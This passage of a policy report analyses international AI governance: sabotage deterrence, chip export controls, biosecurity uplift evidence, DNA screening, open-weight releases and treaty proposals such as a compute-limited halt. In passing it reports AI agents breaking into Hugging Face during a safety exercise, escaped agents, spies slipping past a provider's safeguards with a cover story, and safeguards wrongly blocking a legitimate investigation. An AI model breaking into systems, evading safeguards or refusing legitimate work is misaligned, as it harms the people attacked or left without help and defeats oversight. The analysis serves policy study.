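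The most serious risk is war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argue that MAIM could encourage states to attack early, and that strikes on data centres could lead to a much larger conflict between nuclear powers. Even a covert attack might cause a crisis. Because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, a government expecting sabotage might blame a rival for a software fault, or for a break-in by an escaped AI agent like those of 2026.

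Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. A state that feared for its survival would consider sabotage anyway, and clear warnings would at least make its behaviour more predictable. This is a reasonable argument for discussing sabotage in advance but a weaker one for relying on it, because governments could discuss how to avoid such attacks without threatening to carry them out.

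### When does pressure lead to a deal?

Pressure gives a state a reason to comply only if the state believes that complying will ease the pressure. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will keep them safe.

Suppose a state gains B by continuing a forbidden project and would suffer harm H from an attack. If p is the chance of an attack when it continues and q is the chance of an attack when it stops, it does better to stop only if

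(p − q)H > B.

If B is 10, H is 40, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, the left side is 20 and the state should stop. If the state thinks the chance of an attack after it stops is 0.4, rather than 0.1, the left side falls to 8 and it should continue. If a rival raised both chances equally, the threat would be more frightening, but the state would have no more reason to stop.

Some governments have concluded that a state that complies with demands to disarm still runs a high risk of being attacked. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. A state that stopped an AI project under threat of sabotage would also have to prove that it had stopped, so the threat needs many of the same inspections as a treaty. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on such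 threats, may therefore be less of an alternative to verified agreements than it first appears.

The same reasoning applies to chip controls. In the autumn of 2025, the United States and China each imposed new controls on the other, then suspended some of them as part of a trade truce. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year, and China suspended its ban on mineral exports and its newest rare-earth controls. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept minerals flowing. Washington did bargain with its restrictions, but it got minerals in return rather than limits on Chinese AI.

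The November rule strained that bargain. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and urged Washington to settle the matter through consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, however, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban for two months, to 27 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users remained in force. Beijing evidently preferred keeping the truce to retaliating immediately, but the short extension lets it reconsider soon.

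Chinese officials may also wonder whether any concession would end the controls. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy for President Biden, said a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive had driven the decision. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that Democrats in the new Congress are expected to press for stricter controls from January. If the rules depend so much on American domestic politics, Beijing has less reason to offer limits on its AI in exchange for relief.

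Washington could make relief more believable by offering it in small steps. It could, for instance, license a Chinese developer to rent more chips in a monitored data centre as long as the developer followed agreed safety rules. The operator could end the rental if the developer broke the rules, whereas neither government could easily recover chips already installed in China. But Beijing would have to accept that an American decision could interrupt its companies' work, the dependence it has been trying to escape.

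## What can be done about groups that sign nothing?

Governments can threaten each other because they know where to find each other. A terrorist cell or a lone attacker has no territory to strike and no trade to cut off, and often nobody knows who they are until after the attack. An attacker who expects to die also has little to lose from being caught, so by the earlier formula only near-certain detection would deter them. A treaty would not help either, because the group has no weapons programme to trade away and nobody would believe its promise.

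Most criminals want money and would rather stay out of prison, so the police can deter some of them, but only if they can work out who committed a crime. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI took almost seven years to publicly blame a scientist at an army laboratory, who died before any trial.

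Groups that sign no agreements depend on models that others build, because they could not afford to train a frontier model or easily hide the attempt. Rules for developers can therefore affect these groups, even though they would never obey such rules.

### Three routes to a capable model

The easiest way for such a group to use AI is to open an account with a provider. The provider can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns, close the account and tell the police. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A provider can intervene as long as the user keeps coming back, but it can't take back an answer it has already given. The GTG-1002 spies also showed that a good cover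 story can get past a provider's safeguards for a while.

The developer of an open-weight model can intervene only before publishing it. Researchers at the think tank RAND tested several of these models and found them quite comparable to frontier models in ability. Steph Guerra, who leads the work, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the models' safeguards was trivial and cheap. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

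The third route is theft. A terrorist group probably couldn't break into a frontier developer itself, but it might get stolen weights from a criminal gang or a state. The developer can prevent this only by keeping the weights secure, and may not notice a theft for months. The police could in principle recover the weights while the thief has the only stolen copy, but if the thief posts them online, the police have no more chance of recovering every copy than they would with an open-weight model.

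Anyone who takes the second or third route still needs chips. Just holding a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights in memory would take 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each and would cost about $390,000 in total. A small group would probably rent the chips, which gives a cloud company a chance to notice. But many smaller models run on a single home computer, where no company would notice.

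### How much does AI help an attacker?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type not known to cause disease. They randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

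Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five people without AI (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), and the same was true for 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

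So few people finished that the main result is weak. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence that the models of 2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

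The models are also well over a year old. A later analysis of participants' conversations with them by RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, and better models could remove that obstacle. Novices may also have lacked manual skills that are hard to learn from text, since participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Automation might eventually reduce the need for those skills. Hindustan Times describes an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 worked with a robotic laboratory to try out over 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein. The cost per gram fell from $698 to $422, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

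Guerra points out that getting information from a model is only a small part of carrying out an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. If an attacker had a one in five chance of success at each of four steps, the chance of completing all four would be one in 625. If AI doubled the chance of success at one step, the overall chance would double to about one in 313. If it doubled the chance at every step, the overall chance would rise sixteenfold to about one in 39. An AI that helped modestly with every step could therefore be more dangerous than one that helped a lot with only one, and tests that examine each step separately could miss this.

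Cyberattacks require no such physical steps, and the evidence that AI helps with them is stronger, including the $1,000 Firefox attacks described earlier. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It argues that governments should consider what a model can do as well as how far it trails the most advanced models.

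Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* finds that AI developers, in their reports, and the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so it will depend heavily on companies whose models it may need to criticise.

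### Making states answerable

A group that ignores every treaty still operates from some country, and that country's government can be held to its commitments. The main precedent is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act for no government. It requires every state to refuse to help them get such weapons, to adopt and enforce laws against their efforts, and to control the weapons and related materials on its own territory.

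These duties bind every state, including those that never agreed to them. Chatham House, a London think tank, explains that the Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which let it use its binding powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The vote was unanimous, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (2024) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The great powers probably found it easier to agree because they were restricting people whom none of them represented and giving up none of their own weapons.

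Compliance is harder to establish. States report to a committee of all the UN Security Council's members. The Council created it for two years and has extended its mandate several times. The resolution "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months, wording that normally signals a request. Each government describes its own laws, and the committee has no inspectors to check whether anyone enforces them. It also can't impose penalties.

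Some governments want to comply but lack the money, laboratories or trained customs officers. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* notes that the Council asks states that are able to help them to do so. A government that secretly backs a group is a different problem, because it can still file a thorough report on its compliance. If that government is a permanent member of the Council, or has an ally that is, a veto can protect it from punishment.

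The resolution mostly doesn't cover AI. Its controls extend to weapons-related technology on states' own control lists, so a government could perhaps list a model specialised for weapons work. Listing a general-purpose model would be much harder, and the resolution doesn't cover cyberattacks at all. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to criminalise the theft of model weights and regulate the companies that rent out chips. But without some way to check, governments would again be judging their own compliance.

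### Checks on people who rent chips

Governments could require cloud companies to know who their customers are, as banks must. A company might verify a customer's identity and source of payment, ask what the chips are for, and report anything suspicious. Even if these checks failed to stop an attack, the records would help the police afterwards.

America's November rule on remote access was not designed to stop terrorists or criminals. Its threshold of about 760 H100s is nearly 60 times the 13 needed to hold the trillion-weight model. Checks meant to stop them would have to cover far smaller customers, most of them ordinary businesses.

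Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, ten of whom are planning an attack. If its check catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 10,000 innocent customers along with the nine. Renting a few chips is not very suspicious. Customers can also lie, as Anthropic says many did to distil Claude, and a company that rents out bare computers usually knows less about what its customers are doing than Anthropic does. Stricter checks would send some customers to providers in countries without such checks.

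AI companies can vet applicants more closely when they restrict their models' most dangerous abilities to approved users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. There are fewer applicants to check, and they have a reason to put up with questions. This does nothing about models that anyone can download.

### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who wants to make a virus may need DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. These suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. The check works equally well whether the attacker used an AI provider's service, downloaded a model or stole one. An order for a dangerous pathogen's sequence is also much better evidence of harmful intent than the rental of an AI chip, because few people have an innocent reason to want that sequence.

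On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* with a new screening policy. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and verify their customers. They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who violate the policy can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

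The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only people who take federal money. A private buyer can still use a supplier that avoids the cost of screening by not doing it. Many suppliers would like a rule that applies to everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June American DNA makers joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for a law. FAI is a think tank that helped organise the letter. Bills are before both houses of Congress.

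王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide limit leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for laboratory machines cover only new ones, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. The standards agency that must test the screening systems may not get enough money to do so. The screening software also needs constant attention. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past it, though screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

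The United States can't order a foreign supplier to screen customers in its own country. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that requirements for selling into the American market could spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers would want access. This wouldn't require a treaty, but it would give no incentive to a supplier that sold only to local customers.

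### Should developers publish their weights?

The case against publishing a model is that nobody can undo it, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. With a closed model, a provider that finds a weakness can fix it for every user at once.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face needed such models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Many of the signatories have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that people run open models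 on.

Releasing model weights openly can also limit concentrations of power. If every capable model were closed, a few companies, and the governments with authority over them, would decide who could use AI and for what. No government can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. That is a serious problem if the model helps terrorists, but it also gives people valuable protection against an abusive government. This protection is limited, because a company with a million chips can do far more with the same weights than a citizen with one computer.

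The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from competition law so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, the laboratories would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank mainly worries that the world will come to rely on Chinese open models, so its proposal would probably put more capable weights into circulation.

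Chinese experts also worry about misuse. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given area, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model falls safely short of the company's red lines.

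DeepSeek will test models without the filters on its online service, since those filters don't come with a download. Approval for the online service does not count as approval to publish, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). These rules are sensible, but DeepSeek wrote them and can change them. DeepSeek also compares each new model with existing open ones, so one reckless release by any developer raises the level that DeepSeek can publish without further checks. A new model may add little harm when a stronger one is already available, though a weaker model that runs on cheaper hardware could still reach more people.

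It makes sense to judge each kind of risk separately because open models help defenders more against some risks than others. A company can use an open model to find and fix a flaw in its software, sometimes within days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for a model good at cybersecurity than for one good at virology. Even in cybersecurity, a developer could give defenders the model first and publish the weights later. The delay would need to be long enough for users to install the fixes, as the Firefox attacks showed.

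## What agreements have been proposed, and how would they handle a cheat?

DeepSeek and other developers can rewrite their own conditions for publishing a model at any time. Governments that want rules a rival can't drop so easily would need an agreement. Some proposals would halt the most dangerous work, and others would make developers pass tests before releasing a model. A coalition could also start without the rival and reward countries that join later. Under the most cautious proposals, governments would develop ways of slowing AI before deciding how much to slow it. Any of these agreements would eventually have to deal with a member that keeps inspectors out when the evidence against it is unclear.

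### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, includes a complete draft treaty with 15 articles. Its members would promise never to build superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit the compute used in training.

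| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Developers already exceed these limits. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the 10²⁴ limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The draft also allows exemptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

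Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it would use. On-site inspectors from both the US and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only training methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be little use for a banned run.

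The draft also bans research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over unmonitored sites. Without such a ban, developers could keep improving AI under the same compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

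An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that organises inspections. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could change the treaty for everyone without their votes.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large AI clusters. The draft also allows members to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb a forbidden project in any country. Joining would therefore be the only way to keep a large cluster without risking an attack.

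### Tests before release

In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to regulate AI more like aircraft. The plan, summarised in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026), follows the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Outside experts would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block the release of an unsafe model.

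Amodei's plan is for a national law, but countries could also connect their laws the way they do in aviation. The FAA assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't start new routes to the United States. An international AI body could check national regulators in the same way, and members could keep out models from countries that failed. American officials then wouldn't need to see the weights of Chinese models, and Chinese officials wouldn't need to see the weights of American ones.

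Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require an authority to approve training runs in advance. Two of those, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, also license developers or users and include switches for turning off chips.

Requiring tests before release would allow much more progress than a halt, and the public would still get new models. But even before it is tested or released, a model can do research or attack networks from its developer's data centre. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. A government that built a model for its own secret use might never apply to release it.

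### A coalition that starts without the rival

Most of the companies that frontier chips depend on are in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. These four governments could agree on rules among themselves, leave China out at first, and offer a reliable supply of chips to any country that accepted the same rules. A country that imports its chips, such as Brazil, might accept inspections in exchange for that supply.

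*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls that such a coalition could use, including a "Compute Pause Button" that could prevent training runs above an agreed size. Governments would track chips as they were made, cap production and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. Cloud companies would have to check their customers, and inspectors could visit data centres.

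Another of their measures is offline licensing, in which built-in software lets a chip run only while it has a valid licence. The coalition could stop a member's chips by refusing to renew their licences, even if the chips had no internet connection.

A coalition has little power over a rival that makes its own chips. It might also push the rival to make more of them, as the American export controls may already have done. The pause-button proposal has no measures for finding hidden data centres. The later comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten shows this gap, although Koopmanschap had helped write the proposal.

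### A slower race

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter later reached 1,224 signatures. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees asked governments to prepare for a slowdown but did not yet ask for one.

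The letter's reasoning resembles the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Its signatories think that companies may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. According to The AI Daily Brief, they also argue that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of faster AI development, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

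Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, arguing that companies should start slowing down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it making models safer.

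Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so the evaluators could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Amodei expects this last step to be much harder.

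Anthropic committed to the evaluators and has begun working with them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### The four proposals compared

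The table describes each family as its supporters might implement it. Only the halt has a full treaty text, so some entries for the other families are reasonable extensions of the proposals.

| | Halt | Tests before release | Coalition | Slower race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits on research | No wide release until a model passes its tests | Members use chips only within agreed limits | No fixed limit yet |
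| Required members | United States and China | Countries with frontier developers | Main chip-supplying countries | Leading American companies, then other democracies, then China |
| Verification | Inspectors, chip registers and national intelligence | Outside testers and checks on regulators | Chip tracking, inspectors and customer checks | Evaluators inside companies |
| Response to a violation | Shutdown, sanctions, then sabotage or force | Blocked release | No new chips or licences | Publicity, plus penalties if governments pass laws |
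| Treatment of outsiders | No chip sales, and possible attack on forbidden projects | Loss of access to members' markets | Chips if they join | Continued chip controls on China |
| Weakest point | Either great power can veto action against itself | Secret use before release | A rival with its own chips | No hold over a foreign government |

### A locked hall

Suppose a member country, which could be the United States, China or any other, has declared that one of its data centres only runs models that have already been trained. A power meter then detects the regular rise and fall in power use typical of training in a hall with 10,000 H100s. The operator blames faulty power equipment, which could be true. Inspectors ask to look inside, but the government refuses because the hall is used for secret military work.

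Under the MIRI draft, the refusal would itself break the rules, because members accept continuous checks at every declared site. Sensitive sites may have fewer foreign visitors, but inspectors must still be able to tell what the chips are doing. If they can't, the chips have to be switched off until they can.

Any other member could also complain. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Council then ordered a challenge inspection, the government would have 24 hours to open the hall, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

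If the hall were in Brazil, the United States and China could order the inspection together. If Brazil kept refusing, it could face sanctions or lose its AI chips. If the hall were in the United States or China, that country could veto both the shutdown and the inspection. Its rival would have only its own intelligence, ordinary diplomatic pressure and Article XII, which permits "Protective Actions" such as cyberattacks and military strikes. A member may take such actions without a prior vote if it has credible evidence of a forbidden project.

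Scher and colleagues try to limit such attacks by requiring the attacker to use proportionate force, explain itself publicly and stop when the danger ends, while the other side promises not to retaliate. But a government that has just locked out inspectors is unlikely to keep that promise when its data centre is attacked. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but both governments sit on it and either could probably block a ruling. An unclear meter reading could therefore lead quite quickly to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

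The timetable may also be too slow. Even if the Council decided immediately, allowing five days for an explanation and then 24 hours' notice would take six days. At half their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, more than twice the limit. That may be tolerable, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. But 100,000 chips would do ten times as many operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4.

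A testing body could respond immediately by withholding approval. It would not have to prove that anybody had cheated, since a developer may not release a model until it passes. This could work well if the hall were training a commercial product, but it would not stop a military model that nobody planned to release, unless the body could also demand entry, as nuclear inspectors sometimes can.

The history of nuclear inspections is discouraging here. In the early 1990s, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after other governments supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and it later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, despite the risk of sanctions.

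A coalition with offline licensing could stop the chips without anyone entering the hall. If a 30-day licence had been renewed the day before the alarm, the chips could run for another 29 days, long enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Weekly licences would be safer, but they would give the coalition more power over its members, and a false alarm could switch off legitimate work sooner. Older chips would not have this lock. The other members would struggle to cut off the United States, which designs most of the chips. If the hall were in China and China had not joined, the coalition would have no right to inspect it.

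In Amodei's plan, an evaluator working inside the company could report the locked door the same day. The company might open it to protect its reputation, and an American regulator could penalise it for refusing if a suitable law existed. But neither the company nor the regulator could easily overrule the Pentagon if the Pentagon had ordered the door locked. An evaluator in California would have no access to a hall in China unless Beijing agreed to the third step.

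The case suggests changing the MIRI draft so that neither great power can veto a temporary shutdown of a single hall while keeping inspectors out. The Council would not have to decide whether anybody had cheated, and the host could end the shutdown by letting inspectors in. A rival might raise false alarms to disrupt honest work, so members would need a yearly limit on how many they could raise, like the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country. Both governments would lose some freedom, but each would have a much less dangerous response to suspicion than a cyberattack.

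### Would a halt favour cheats and outsiders?

If everyone else stopped, a secret project could get ahead without hurrying. Scher and colleagues answer that chip tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers would make a large project hard to hide, and that the threat of enforcement would deter governments from trying. But they accept that the agreement could fail, and that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a hidden project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves.

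A country could also break the rules openly. Because the draft keeps existing chips in use, a government could expel the inspectors and start training in data centres it already had. Destroying the chips and the factories would protect better against this, since a cheat might then need ten years or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this, because people would lose the benefits of today's AI. They rely instead on governments acting quickly, which is plausible only if leaders fear superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

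The same worry applies to countries that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect nearly every country to follow if the United States and China lead, and they propose denying chips to the rest. Denying chips is a good way to handle countries that import them, as long as the two powers keep working together. If they fell out, each might start supplying friendly countries with the chips that the agreement had denied them.

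### Who would hold the power?

Registers of chips, approval of training runs and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government control its people. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They think between one and ten people could end up controlling such a system. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

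This compares the halt with a race, but not with the milder proposals, which would need less surveillance. It also doesn't answer a complaint that India or France might reasonably make, which is that under the draft Washington and Beijing could inspect everybody's chips and rewrite everybody's rules, while each kept a veto over action against itself. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might later get seats on the Council. Each new seat would make the agreement fairer, but it would also add a veto because of the consensus rule.

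The slower race, by contrast, would give companies too much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei can answer that the evaluators come from outside and that he has since asked for legislation. But until a law passes, each company decides how far to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's idea of good practice is badly inadequate, so persuading competitors to copy it may not make the race safe.

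Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's September plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does say that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep the controls on chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He regards an authoritarian lead as a danger in its own right. But his plan would ask China to slow down while accepting a permanent disadvantage, so Beijing would have little to gain by agreeing. Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

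### Tools first or limits first?

The employees' letter proposes that governments build the tools before setting any limits. Scher and colleagues warn against waiting long, because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks. Chips would also spread to more places during the wait.

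But Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the full treaty at once, and they describe smaller steps that could lead there. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Next, they would exchange confidential lists of their most important AI systems and data centres each year, and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test the inspections meant to confirm compliance. Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could probably support the early steps even if they don't want a halt. Each government would also learn how the other handles an awkward request for access before having to rely on its answer.

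## What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of the small early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, such as warning each other about dangerous incidents. Their agreements so far amount to a few sentences, some of them unwritten. The value of each agreement depends on whether it has a published text that defines its terms, whether each side can check that the other complies, and what happens if one side doesn't.

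### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their public accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing, and neither account defined human control.

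The commitment is narrower than one the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima wording covers only the decision itself. A president could respect it while relying on an AI system to identify an incoming attack, estimate how many minutes were left and recommend a response.

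Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command system, and there is no penalty for breaking the understanding. This matters less here because neither leader has much to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. In the earlier formula, almost no monitoring is enough to deter a state that has almost nothing to gain from cheating. The understanding was still useful because China had not made this commitment in public before, but it is little evidence of whether the two governments could agree to limit something that either of them wanted to do.

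### The two texts of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Trade officials did much of the work on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations. The ministry presumably did not count the Geneva talks, which took place outside the trade consultations.

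Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own summary of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes the passage on AI from each summary. Both passages are only three sentences long.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
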